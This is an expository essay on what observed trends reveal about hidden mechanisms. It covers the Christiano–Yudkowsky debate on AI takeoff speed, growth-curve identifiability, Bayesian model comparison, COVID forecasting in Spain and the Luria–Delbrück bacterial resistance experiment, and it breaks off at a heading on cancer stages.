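# What an observed trend can show about the hidden process behind it

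## Visible trends and the hidden processes behind them

A trend is a series of measurements of one quantity over time, such as a firm's yearly revenue, the number of influenza cases that clinics report each week, or the best score of any AI system on a fixed test. People mostly study a trend to learn what produces it, because that determines what the quantity will do next. The visible variable is the quantity being measured, and the hidden mechanism is the process that produces it, which nobody observes directly. Epidemiologists, economists and engineers routinely infer the mechanism from the variable. A standard difficulty is that two accounts of the mechanism can fit every measurement to date and still imply different values for the next one.

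Suppose the clinics in a town report 50 cases of an infection in January, 100 in February, 200 in March and 400 in April. The infection may be spreading, or it may be holding steady while the clinics test twice as many people each month. Both explanations fit the case counts exactly, so plotting the counts more carefully won't distinguish them, but knowing the number of tests will. If the clinics ran 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tests, then 5 per cent came back positive every month, and the growth in cases came from the testing, assuming the same sort of people kept turning up.

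Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence follow the same pattern. Researchers track AI progress by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, by the revenue of AI companies, and by the length of the tasks that a system can complete. These numbers have risen, often along fairly regular curves. People disagree about whether the curves eventually lead to what this report calls the decisive capability, which is the ability to carry on science, industry and AI research without human help, well enough to transform the world.

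### Two hypotheses about AI

Under the single-process hypothesis, the decisive capability lies further along the process that the present trend measures, while under the separate-process hypothesis it comes from a different process that the trend measures little or not at all. The best-known defenders of roughly these positions, though neither uses these labels, are respectively Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of catastrophe from AI for about two decades. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, sets out their disagreement.

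Christiano starts from the common observation that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself. When many people want the technology, somebody builds the worse version first. He therefore expects people to have sold, used and measured very powerful AI before anyone builds AI of overwhelming power. He accepts that clever ideas sometimes produce large jumps, but he expects fewer of them as money and researchers pour into a field, because a crowded field finds its easy improvements early.

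Yudkowsky expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with something like the breadth of human thought) to arrive as a separate event, not necessarily as the culmination of earlier developments. His main evidence is the human species. Natural selection made a fairly small number of changes to an ape's brain, and the result was an animal that could eventually build nuclear reactors, though nothing in its ancestry had prepared it to do so. Chimpanzees share most of our design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues for a more specific version of this view, in which a still undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" would constitute a future paradigm of AI. He takes the human brain as proof that such a core can exist.

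Christiano replies to the argument from apes that natural selection was not optimizing for useful or powerful animals, so usefulness could leap when it happened to evolve. AI companies are trying to produce useful systems, and quantities that people work hard to improve tend to change gradually. Yudkowsky answers that the leap still shows that somewhere in the space of possible minds, a small change in design brings a very wide change in ability. That seems right, and the human case shows that such a leap is possible. But it is a single case, from a process that searches very differently from an engineering team, and it gives little guidance on how likely AI developers are to come across a leap of their own.

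Yudkowsky's and Christiano's camps both compare AI with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, but they draw different conclusions from it, so the shared history does little to settle their disagreement. For Yudkowsky, the Flyer corresponds to AGI. It flew when earlier machines hadn't, and nobody could have predicted the date from a chart of travel times. Christiano's side thinks the equivalent of that first flight has already happened, with something like AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 drew the field towards deep learning. On this reading, AI has since been in the long period of engineering between a machine that barely flies and an airline.

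Yudkowsky adds that the Flyer needed no new kind of steel. A process can use familiar ingredients and still count as separate here if existing measurements don't track it.

### One area or two

The difference is easier to see on a map where each point is a task that a mind might perform and the shaded points are tasks that AI systems can do. Benchmarks are how people check the shading at scattered points.

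Tasks can be pictured as points on a map, with those that can already be done shaded. If the single-process hypothesis is true, there is one shaded area, and it grows outward toward the decisive tasks. Anyone who knew how far away those tasks were and how quickly the edge was moving could estimate when the area would reach them, but nobody knows how to measure the distance. If the separate-process hypothesis is true, a second area is growing elsewhere, or will start to. While it is small, it contains none of the tasks that people test, so it doesn't affect any score. The visible area keeps expanding at its usual pace, but the second area reaches the decisive tasks first.

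Until that happens, the two maps can agree at every point anyone checks. Measuring the visible area more precisely won't locate a second one. Finding one would require looking at different points, for instance at small experimental systems that score badly on the usual tests but learn in some way the leading systems can't.

The picture does exaggerate the separation, which is a matter of degree. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander responds to people who say that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind today's chatbots) can never become AGI, and that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He asks how much of a new paradigm it needs. He lists the landmarks on the way to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots that learn from human feedback in 2022,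 and models that reason in steps before they answer in 2024. He then treats the list as an evolutionary tree. A future system that branches off after the transformer would share chips, data and much of its training method with today's models, so present trends would capture a good part of its progress. One that branches off before deep learning might share little beyond the chips. The need for some new idea therefore does not by itself mean that AGI is far off.

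A single process can produce a sudden jump in the visible variable, even though the jump looks like the arrival of a second area. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, in Chicago in 1942, the pile was almost the same, but every chain reaction in it died away. After one more small change of the same kind, the reaction sustained itself. If AI has a similar threshold, the present process could produce the decisive capability abruptly.

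### What "slow" and "fast" takeoff mean

Much of this argument is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to having an overwhelming one. "Slow" and "fast" describe how much visible impact comes first. In 2018 Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output has recently grown at roughly 3 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. The terms are unfortunate, because even a slow takeoff would therefore include an unprecedented economic boom. In a fast takeoff, as Yudkowsky imagines it, growth looks more or less ordinary until very near the end.

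Alexander goes further in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, arguing that the "slow" curve is higher than the fast one at every point, because AI has more effect at each stage on the way up. This depends on how the curves are lined up. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's earlier version of the idea treats the arrival of superintelligence as a fixed date. If both curves start from today instead, the slow one may begin its climb shortly before the fast one peaks, and reach the top later. Both ways of lining up the curves are legitimate, but the first addresses how much warning there will be before superintelligence, and the second addresses how soon large effects will come.

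Evidence about the hidden mechanism bears on the speed of takeoff only through further assumptions about how the process develops. A single process does tend to go with slow takeoff, and a separate process with fast takeoff. Alexander's story for a fast takeoff, for example, is a single key insight that turns pattern-matchers into real intelligence. But one continuous process can also speed up sharply. As AI systems take over more of the research that improves AI, the early stages take slightly less time than one would naively expect and the later stages take much less. A new paradigm could also start out weak and need ten years of engineering, with plenty of visible impact along the way.

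### How far an observation should move the odds

The tool for weighing a measurement between two hypotheses is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is under one hypothesis, divided by how probable it is under the other. For an observation E and hypotheses A and B,

likelihood ratio = P(E given A) / P(E given B)

and, by Bayes' rule,

odds of A against B after seeing E = odds before × likelihood ratio.

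Suppose a visible variable has been growing by about a third each year. Next year's growth has an 80 per cent chance of falling between 30 and 36 per cent under hypothesis A, and a 20 per cent chance under hypothesis B. A person who starts at even odds and then sees growth within that range multiplies the odds by 80/20 and ends at 4 to 1 for A. If growth falls outside the range, the ratio is 20/80 and the person ends at 4 to 1 for B. The result also depends on the starting odds, so someone who began at 9 to 1 for B would still favour B by 9 to 4 after seeing growth within the range.

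In this example, growth inside the band is likely under A and possible but unlikely under B. Nearly every hypothesis is compatible with nearly any observation, so compatibility is weak support for a hypothesis. It is still a good defence against a claim of refutation. Odds of 4 to 1 against B leave it with a 20 per cent chance of being true.

The problem in the AI case is that the separate-process hypothesis is not much like B. Yudkowsky expects most measurable trends to continue for at least the next step, partly because developers aim at whatever the benchmarks measure, so an on-trend year is likely under both hypotheses. The table starts from even odds and compares the example with two other cases. All the percentages are invented.

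| Chance of growth inside the band, under A | Same, under B | Odds after a year inside | Odds after a year outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 for A | 4 to 1 for B |
| 95% | 85% | about 1.1 to 1 for A | 3 to 1 for B |
| 90% | 90% | even | even |

If the chance of an on-trend year is 95 per cent under A and 85 per cent under the alternative, six such years in a row only about double the odds in favour of A. One year outside the band cancels the evidence from roughly ten years inside it. This calculation overstates the evidence from a long run of smooth data, because it treats each year as an independent test, and successive years share companies, chips and many methods. The direction of a miss also matters. Growth that drops below the band because investors lost interest is little evidence for a hidden second process. Defenders of the separate-process view expect breaks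 upward, so a careful comparison would give misses above and below the band separate probabilities.

### What the inference needs

Anyone doing this arithmetic has to choose a metric before seeing the data. Alexander reports Yudkowsky's complaint that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which metric to graph, even if it didn't look gradual beforehand. If ten candidate metrics each have an independent 30 per cent chance of looking smooth even when the separate-process hypothesis is true, the chance that at least one looks smooth is 97 per cent. A smooth graph that somebody picks afterwards is therefore almost no evidence against that hypothesis. Looking for jumps afterwards has the same problem. The hypotheses also have to apply to the metric. The distance a powered aeroplane could fly jumped from zero in 1903, while the cost of carrying a passenger a mile did not change.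 Christiano's claim concerns quantities like the second, which many people are already trying to improve.

Both sides then have to state probabilities for the same observation, because a likelihood ratio compares the two. If a forecaster gives each of twenty surprising events a 5 per cent probability and two of them happen, she learns something about her own forecasts. But she can't tell whether a rival would have done better until the rival gives probabilities for the same twenty events.

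The two sets of numbers also have to differ somewhere that people can check in time. The AI dispute has the most trouble meeting this condition, because both camps predict much the same trends over the next year or two. Christiano expects smooth growth to continue until it transforms the world, while Yudkowsky expects business as usual until a sharp break. Their predictions differ most at the very end, when the answer is least useful, and in 2021 they spent a good deal of effort looking for earlier points of disagreement. Sometimes the available measurements can't single out one mechanism even in principle. The problem then lacks identifiability, and people have to measure something else to get an answer.

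## How early data can tell growth models apart

Two accounts of a hidden mechanism are easier to compare if we write each one as an equation for the visible variable and work out when their predictions start to differ. Three equations cover most of the growth curves that people argue about. Each gives the rate of change of a quantity y, written dy/dt, in terms of y's current value.

In exponential growth the speed is proportional to the level:

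dy/dt = r y, which gives y(t) = y₀ e^(rt)

Here y₀ is the starting level and r is the growth rate. The quantity doubles every 0.69/r years, however large it gets.

Logistic growth adds a ceiling K:

dy/dt = r y (1 − y/K), which gives y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) e^(−rt))

Far below the ceiling, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling and flattens after that. Like other S-shaped curves, it is called a sigmoid.

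In hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises in proportion to the level:

dy/dt = a y², which gives y(t) = y₀ / (1 − t/T), with T = 1/(a y₀)

The formula goes to infinity at time T. No real quantity can, so a hyperbola only ever describes a process for a while.

Dividing dy/dt by y gives the growth rate relative to the current level. On a plot of that rate against the level, exponential growth is a flat line, logistic growth is a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling, and hyperbolic growth is a straight line that rises from the origin. These rates are noisy because each comes from the difference between two readings. If each reading has an error of 10 per cent, the rate over a year has an error of about 14 percentage points.

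Researchers borrowed a version of this diagnostic from cancer cell biology and applied it to the area that coral covers on the Great Barrier Reef. They found a phase of growth that the standard sigmoid models leave out. According to a summary from the British Ecological Society, almost half of the reefs recovering from low cover grew more slowly per unit of cover at first, then followed the usual S-shaped recovery. *Mathematical modelling and uncertainty quantification for analysis of biphasic coral reef recovery* (2024) notes that this slow phase lasts about four years on average.

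### How soon a ceiling shows

If a logistic curve with ceiling K and an exponential have the same starting level y₀ and the same initial growth rate, then when the logistic curve reaches y, it is below the exponential by the fraction (y − y₀)/(K − y₀). If it started far below the ceiling, this fraction is roughly y/K, so a quantity at 3 per cent of its ceiling is about 3 per cent below the exponential.

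If a single reading has a typical error of 10 per cent, nobody can detect the ceiling from it until the level is near 10 per cent of the ceiling. Even then, with normally distributed errors, a reading exactly on the logistic curve favours it over the exponential by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. At 20 per cent of the ceiling, the ratio is about 7. A quantity that follows the logistic curve and starts out doubling yearly takes about 3.2 years (ln 9/0.69) to climb from 10 per cent of its ceiling to half of it, and two years to climb from 20 per cent to half.

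Averaging a hundred independent readings reduces the error to 1 per cent, which could reveal the ceiling earlier, when the quantity is at 1 per cent of it, 6.6 years before the halfway point. But that assumes the observer knows the initial growth rate exactly. Observers usually have to estimate it from the same readings, and a slightly lower rate with no ceiling would produce much of the same early shortfall.

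*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) traces a long line of failed forecasts to the difficulty of estimating a ceiling from early data. Early readings contain plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the damping term (1 − y/K), and the reverse is true past the midpoint. Fits to early data tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, whatever their true values. The paper's main example is peak oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have repeatedly forecast an imminent peak since then, while production went on rising. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise reports an extremely wide confidence region for a logistic ceiling when the data stop around the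 middle of the curve. Anyone fitting a ceiling to AI capability scores faces the same difficulty.

Sandberg and colleagues sensibly recommend learning about the mechanism from other sources, but their simulation does little to support this. They drew five noisy readings from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. However, they had initially treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so the average guess was already 1 before they saw any data. The estimates also varied more when they supplied the growth rate, with a spread of 0.19 compared with 0.14.

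### How soon an acceleration shows

On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If T is ten years away, the quantity doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25. The table compares this hyperbola with an exponential that doubles every 5 years. Both start at 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 141 | 133 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 |
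| 7.5 | 283 | 400 |
| 8.75 | 336 | 800 |

Data from one doubling can't distinguish the exponential curve from the hyperbola. Both reach 200 in year 5, and halfway there they differ by only 6 per cent. The gap passes 10 per cent just after year 6 and reaches 41 per cent by the end of the hyperbola's second doubling, a difference that an observer whose measurements have 10 per cent noise would find hard to miss.

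Even so, two doublings are not enough to identify a hyperbola. Doubling times of 5 and then 2.5 years also fit a trend break, a lasting change in the growth rate after which growth is exponential again. The third doubling would then take another 2.5 years, instead of the 1.25 years a hyperbola predicts. But if growth is hyperbolic, by the end of the third doubling it would be only 1.25 years from reaching infinity, unless something stopped it first. Long records contain more doublings and so allow a better test. Researchers have fitted a hyperbola to one such record, the sizes of ships.

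### A fast component inside a slow total

Neither a ceiling nor a steady acceleration captures the separate-process hypothesis. A simple model of it treats the visible variable as a sum. Let the main part start at 100 and grow at a rate of 0.3 a year, and let the hidden part start at 0.1 and grow at 1.5:

V(t) = 100 e^(0.3t) + 0.1 e^(1.5t)

The main part then multiplies by 1.35 each year and the hidden part by about 4.5.

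| Year | Main part | Hidden part | Visible total | Growth rate of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 182 | 2 | 184 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 332 | 40 | 372 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 448 | 181 | 629 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 605 | 810 | 1,415 | 0.99 |

After t years, the hidden part is 0.001 e^(1.2t) times the size of the main part. It reaches 5 per cent of the main part after ln 50/1.2, or about 3.3 years, and equals it after ln 1000/1.2, or about 5.8 years. Observers who can detect a 5 per cent excess over the old trend therefore have about 2.5 years of warning before the hidden part equals the main part.

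The warning period equals ln 20 divided by the difference between the growth rates, so it does not depend on the hidden part's starting size. If the hidden part began a thousand times smaller, it would catch up 5.8 years later but still give 2.5 years of warning. If it grew at a rate of 3 a year, it would give only 1.1 years. Better measurement helps moderately: detecting an excess of 1 per cent would lengthen the original warning period from 2.5 years to 3.8.

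An upward bend in a trend is poor evidence that a separate process has arrived. On the plot of growth rate against level, this total starts flat and then rises, but a single accelerating process can do the same. The two curves differ clearly only when the total's growth rate levels off near 1.5, and by then the hidden part makes up most of the total.

Now suppose the hidden part adds nothing to the total until it is as large as the main part, much as a machine might earn nothing until it works. The total then follows 100 e^(0.3t) exactly for 5.8 years and doubles at once, from about 562 to 1,125. This discontinuity, a jump above the extrapolated trend, equals 2.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, because the old trend took 2.3 years to double. The earlier readings give no warning of the jump. They would have been the same without the hidden part, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1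 however many there are. A lower threshold leaves some warning. If the hidden part starts to count at a size of 100, the total jumps by 25 per cent after 4.6 years, 1.2 years before the parts are equal.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about which version of this model applies. On Christiano's view, the hidden part would contribute to revenue while still small. On Yudkowsky's view, it might contribute almost nothing until it works, in which case measuring revenue more precisely would give little or no extra warning.

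### Structural and practical identifiability

The version with the threshold is not structurally identifiable, because even perfect readings of the total could not establish that the hidden part exists. Practical identifiability is a stricter standard, which a model meets only if the noisy, limited data available determine its parameters closely enough to be useful.

The simplest structural failure is exponential growth at a rate a + b. A growth rate of 0.3 produces the same curve whether a and b are 0.1 and 0.2 or 0.25 and 0.05. *A nonparametric approach to practical identifiability of nonlinear mixed effects models* (2025) describes a partial solution. If many populations each have their own a and b, an analyst who knows the general form of the variation can recover the two averages from the spread of growth rates, but can't tell which average belongs to which process.

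A less obvious case comes from Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*. They add a death rate δ to a logistic model of cells in a dish:

dC/dt = r C (1 − C/K) − δ C

The curve depends on only two combinations of the three parameters, r − δ and K(1 − δ/r). The middle row of the table has the parameter values that Liu and colleagues use, and the other rows have values chosen to produce the same curve. Rates are per hour and levels are in cells per square millimetre.

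| Growth rate r | Death rate δ | Capacity K | Level where growth stops | Same, after lowering K by 1,300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 3,900 | 2,600 | 1,733 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 5,200 | 2,600 | 1,950 |

Someone who only watches the dish can't tell whether the cells never die or die at half the rate they multiply. Liu and colleagues consider an experiment that lowers the capacity, for instance by changing the supply of nutrients. The dish would then settle at a different level in each case, so an experimenter who knows the size of the cut could tell the two apart.

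Sandberg and colleagues construct a sigmoid that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then starts to slow. Even infinitely many perfect readings from below that point can't show where the ceiling is, because they fit every sufficiently high ceiling equally well. They get much the same effect by simulating an infection in a population split into two groups, one with a tenth of the people and the other with the rest. Two quite different settings for the groups' immunity and incubation periods yield the same case counts for 18 days, after which the counts diverge sharply.

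Practical identifiability is a matter of degree, and analysts often assess it with the profile likelihood. They fix one parameter at a series of trial values, refit all the others each time, and record how much worse the fit becomes. The trial values whose log-likelihood stays within 1.92 of the maximum make up an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval. If the fit hardly worsens over a huge range, the data don't determine that parameter.

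Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models*, applied this method to measurements of regrowing hard coral. They compared the logistic model with two other sigmoids. In the Gompertz model the growth rate per unit is r ln(K/y), which falls steeply at low levels, and in the Richards model it is r(1 − (y/K)^b), where the extra parameter b sets how late the slowdown comes. The data were sufficient to identify the parameters of the logistic model but not those of the other two. With the Gompertz model, the estimated time scale of regrowth was 625 days when they estimated the starting density from the data, and 1,429 days, 2.3 times as long, when they ignored variability in the starting density, as is more usual.

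The logistic model may still be wrong, even though it behaves well here. Sandberg and colleagues warn that if early data contain no information about the ceiling, choosing a formula with an identifiable ceiling produces only "spurious certainty".

What people measure also affects how well they can estimate a parameter. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) propose an index of uncertainty, defined as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the upper to the lower end of a parameter's confidence interval. An index of 1 means the upper end is ten times the lower. In their simulated outbreaks, the index generally fell as the data covered a longer period, but it stayed higher for parameters that case counts reflect only indirectly, such as the time before an infected person becomes infectious. Measuring other quantities as well, such as the numbers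 of infectious and recovered people, substantially improved the estimates of how quickly people became infectious and how quickly they recovered. The researchers point out that a narrow interval can still miss the true value, so a low index doesn't show that a model is correct.

### The penalty for flexible models

A model with adjustable parameters doesn't supply the definite probability that a likelihood ratio needs until somebody decides how plausible each parameter value was beforehand. The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio that results from averaging over those values:

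P(data given model) = average of P(data given parameters), weighted by how plausible the parameters were beforehand

Bayes factor = P(data given model 1) / P(data given model 2)

This automatically penalizes flexible models, because a model that could have fitted many different results spreads its probability over all of them, leaving less for the result that occurred.

Karami and colleagues use the growth law dC/dt = r C^p, where p = 1 gives exponential growth and lower values give slower growth. They consider values only up to 1, but p = 2 would give hyperbolic growth. Suppose one model fixes p at 1 and a more flexible model treats every value from 0 to 2 as equally plausible. If the data put p at 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, both models fit equally well, but the Bayes factor favours the exponential by 8 to 1. With the same standard error, an estimate of 1.2 leaves the models about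 even, and an estimate of 1.3 favours the flexible model by 11 to 1. With early data the standard error might be 0.5 instead, and then an estimate of exactly 1.0 favours the exponential by less than 2 to 1.

The size of the penalty depends on the range the flexible model allowed. If that model had allowed only values from 0.5 to 1.5, the ratio would have been 4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. People therefore have to fix the range before they see the data, for the same reason they have to choose the metric in advance.

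A separate-process hypothesis often allows a break at almost any date. Suppose it gives each of the next 20 years an equal chance. Five years without a break would then be only about 1.3 times (20/15) as likely under a rival hypothesis that predicts no break. Spreading the probability is a bigger disadvantage if the break does come, because the result would have been 20 times as likely under a hypothesis that put all its probability on the right year.

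### Why Spain's epidemic peak was hard to forecast

An epidemic is a good test of these ideas, because the underlying process is fairly well understood and the answer arrives within weeks. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, fitted a model of COVID-19 to Spanish data from March 2020. In their model a fraction q of the people still exposed to infection enters confinement each day, and a fraction p of those in confinement leaves it, whether for essential work or in breach of the rules. Each infected person infects others at a rate β and recovers or dies at a rate that can be called λ. While infections are still a small share of the population, their growth rate starts at β − λ and settles in the long run at

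β p/(p + q) − λ

If the growth rate under confinement is negative, the measures bring the epidemic under control. If it is positive, infections keep growing, but more slowly than before, until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown after a lockdown begins does not prove that the epidemic is under control.

Castro and colleagues found the full range of parameter values that fitted the data up to 29 March. Only 26 per cent of the fits led to a controlled peak, while in the rest the measures only slowed the spread. The peak came around 18 April. An outcome with a 26 per cent chance happens about one time in four, so this is only weak evidence against the forecast. Spain also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, which Castro and colleagues think may have been important in bringing the epidemic under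 control.

The model's formulas imply that the March data were barely enough to tell an epidemic that would peak from one that would keep growing. The preprint version, *Predictability*, lists median fitted values of β = 0.425, q = 0.062, p = 0.007 and λ = 0.021, all per day. With these values, the long-run growth rate is about 2 per cent a day and infections never come under control. Changing p to 0.001, so that one confined person in a thousand goes out each day instead of seven, produces a peak about 54 days after confinement begins. On day 18, when the March data ended, the number of infections differs by only 8 per cent between the two versions. Infections are then growing by about 13 per cent a day with p = 0.007 and 12 per cent with p = 0.001.

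Noise accounts for only part of the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues also generated perfect data from the model, using the median values, and fitted the growing phase. The range of possible trajectories was still wide, so the course of the epidemic remained very uncertain. But only 3 per cent of the trajectories wrongly led to control, so perfect data nearly settled whether the measures would work in this instance. Small errors in the parameters matter much more close to the threshold between control and mere slowing.

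Work on other outbreaks mostly agrees. For SARS in Toronto in 2003, the method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could detect turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that, for Zika in Brazil, estimates of the final number of cases converged once the data ran slightly past the turning point. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* did predict a turning point in advance, with a forecast completed on 10 April 2022 that correctly gave the date as 13 April. That three-day lead is well within the short horizon of reliable prediction that Castro and colleagues allow for.

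According to *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, chance can also leave the final size of an outbreak highly uncertain, even when the forecaster knows the true parameters, because a few random infections early on have large effects later.

### Measuring where the predictions differ

When existing data can't separate two models, researchers need a measurement for which the models predict different results. *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) gave a step-by-step procedure for choosing such experiments. *Design of follow up experiments for improving model discrimination and parameter estimation* explains that the procedure bases its choice on Shannon information, a measure of how far a result is likely to reduce uncertainty. In practice, this usually means measuring where the predictions are furthest apart relative to the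 expected error.

Later readings can be much more useful for telling growth models apart. If a quantity starts at 1 and initially doubles every year, a ceiling of 100 makes it 1 per cent lower after one year, and 24 per cent lower after five, than it would be without a ceiling. The weight of a reading as evidence increases with the square of this gap, so one reading in year 5 is more informative about whether the ceiling exists than 500 readings in year 1.

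That comparison assumes a known growth rate. In 1975 the statisticians Atkinson and Fedorov worked out designs for telling rival models apart, using measurements that the wrong model fits badly even with its best-fitting parameters. In the example, an exponential with a growth rate of 0.64 instead of 0.69 matches the logistic curve at both the start and year 5. The largest remaining gap between the curves is about 10 per cent, near year 3. A good design for these two models therefore needs the late reading and also intermediate ones, which can rule out the slower exponential.

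Instead of waiting for later readings of a trend, researchers can often measure a different quantity now. In the example with the hidden component, that component makes up about 1 per cent of the total in year 2, so its effect on the total is well within the noise. Measuring the component by itself would show that it has already grown twentyfold.

Early data could also have helped tell the two versions of the model for Spain apart. The infection counts on day 18 differed by 8 per cent between the version with a peak and the version without one, while the rates at which people left confinement differed by a factor of seven. Castro and colleagues suggest that mobile-phone location data could provide an estimate of that rate. They caution that a rate measured directly from phones may not be the right number to put into a simple model, because the model's parameters also have to compensate for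 the detail it leaves out.

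## Cases from biology and world modelling

The Spanish forecasters might have done better by measuring something other than infections. In 1943 the biologist Salvador Luria and the physicist Max Delbrück solved a similar problem, about bacteria that survive a virus, without any new kind of measurement. They inferred where resistance came from by looking at how much the number of survivors varied between cultures, because they couldn't infer it from the average.

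### Where resistant bacteria come from

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears as the bacteria die. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because a few bacteria survive and multiply, and their descendants are resistant too. Some biologists thought contact with the virus made those few bacteria resistant. Others thought rare mutations had made them resistant beforehand, and the virus only killed the rest. Testing the survivors could not show which explanation was right, because they and their offspring resist the virus under both.

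The mutation explanation implies that the resistant share of a growing culture should rise, because new mutants keep appearing while the old ones multiply, whereas the share should stay constant if resistance comes from contact with the virus. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) describe trying to measure this share and getting results that varied greatly from day to day. They eventually realised that the mutation explanation predicted this variation.

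If resistance comes from contact with the virus, each bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives. The number of survivors per culture then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutation, the count depends heavily on when the mutation occurs. A mutation in the last generation before the virus arrives produces one resistant bacterium, while one four generations earlier produces 16. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player puts in and occasionally pays a jackpot. The table shows ten invented cultures under each explanation.

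| Origin of resistance | Resistant bacteria in each culture | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact with the virus | 2, 1, 4, 2, 0, 4, 1, 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier mutation | 0, 0, 1, 0, 16, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 22.2 |

The mean doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because each has an unknown rate (the chance of surviving contact or the chance of mutating) that can be chosen to give a mean of 2. But the contact explanation has nothing else to adjust, so its variance must then also be about 2.

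A short calculation shows why mutation makes the variance so large. Suppose a culture ends with N bacteria, after doubling every generation, and each bacterium has a chance u of mutating per generation. There were N/2^s bacteria s generations before the end, so about uN/2^s of them mutated, and each of those mutants left 2^s descendants. That generation therefore contributes

to the mean: (uN/2^s) × 2^s = uN

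to the variance: (uN/2^s) × (2^s)² = uN × 2^s

Every generation adds the same amount to the mean, but mutations ten generations before the end add 1,024 times as much to the variance as mutations in the last one.

Luria and Delbrück first checked that their counting method didn't add variation. They took ten samples from a single culture, which should differ only by chance, and found a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies with a variance of 15. When they grew twenty cultures separately, the mean was 11.35 and the variance was 694. In a larger experiment, 87 cultures had a mean of 28.6 resistant bacteria, but 29 had none and four had more than 200. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the chance that a given culture has none is less than one in a trillion.

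In all but one of Luria and Delbrück's experiments, the counts of resistant bacteria varied even more than their mutation model predicted. For the 87 cultures, the mutation rate they estimated from the share of cultures without resistant bacteria was about a fifth of the rate they estimated from the mean number of resistant bacteria per culture. They attributed both discrepancies to an excess of early mutations. The experiment identified the kind of process at work much more reliably than it measured the rate.

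More direct evidence came from the geneticists Joshua and Esther Lederberg. *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants* (Lederberg and Lederberg, 1952) describes copying the pattern of colonies on one plate onto others. A Macmillan textbook explains how this let them find antibiotic-resistant bacteria that had never been exposed to the antibiotic. Only the copies contained it, and the position of the survivors showed where their relatives were on the original plate. Those relatives turned out to be resistant too, so the resistance must have existed before exposure.

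Still, Luria and Delbrück had compared only two pure explanations, and both processes might operate at once. In *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the two largest experiments from 1943 and added a mixed model, in which some bacteria mutate beforehand and others become resistant on contact. They simulated 30 million cultures for each combination of the two rates, then compared the models using a method that, like a Bayes factor, penalizes the mixture for its extra parameter. The data clearly ruled out contact as the only source of resistance, but did not favour mutation alone over the mixture. In one of the two experiments, neither of these last two models fitted the data well.

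The experiment has this limitation because a few extra survivors per culture, spread evenly, hardly change a variance in the thousands. The test is very good at detecting early mutations but much worse at excluding a small contribution from something else.

Luria and Delbrück were also lucky in their choice of bacteria. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that the strain had no working CRISPR system, a form of immunity in which bacteria store pieces of a virus's DNA and pass them on to their descendants. Perhaps half of bacteria have such a system, and it would have made the results harder to interpret. In their 1943 paper, Luria and Delbrück claimed proof only "in our case" and left open whether the same holds for other bacteria and viruses.

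The test can also give the opposite result. *A role for the stringent response in ciprofloxacin resistance in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports a similar experiment with an antibiotic and a different bacterium, in which the number of resistant colonies per plate closely followed a Poisson distribution. The researchers concluded that these mutants had arisen on the plates containing the drug, and that the drug had probably contributed to the mutations. This makes the original result more convincing, because a method that always found earlier mutation could not distinguish between the explanations.

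### How many stages cancer has

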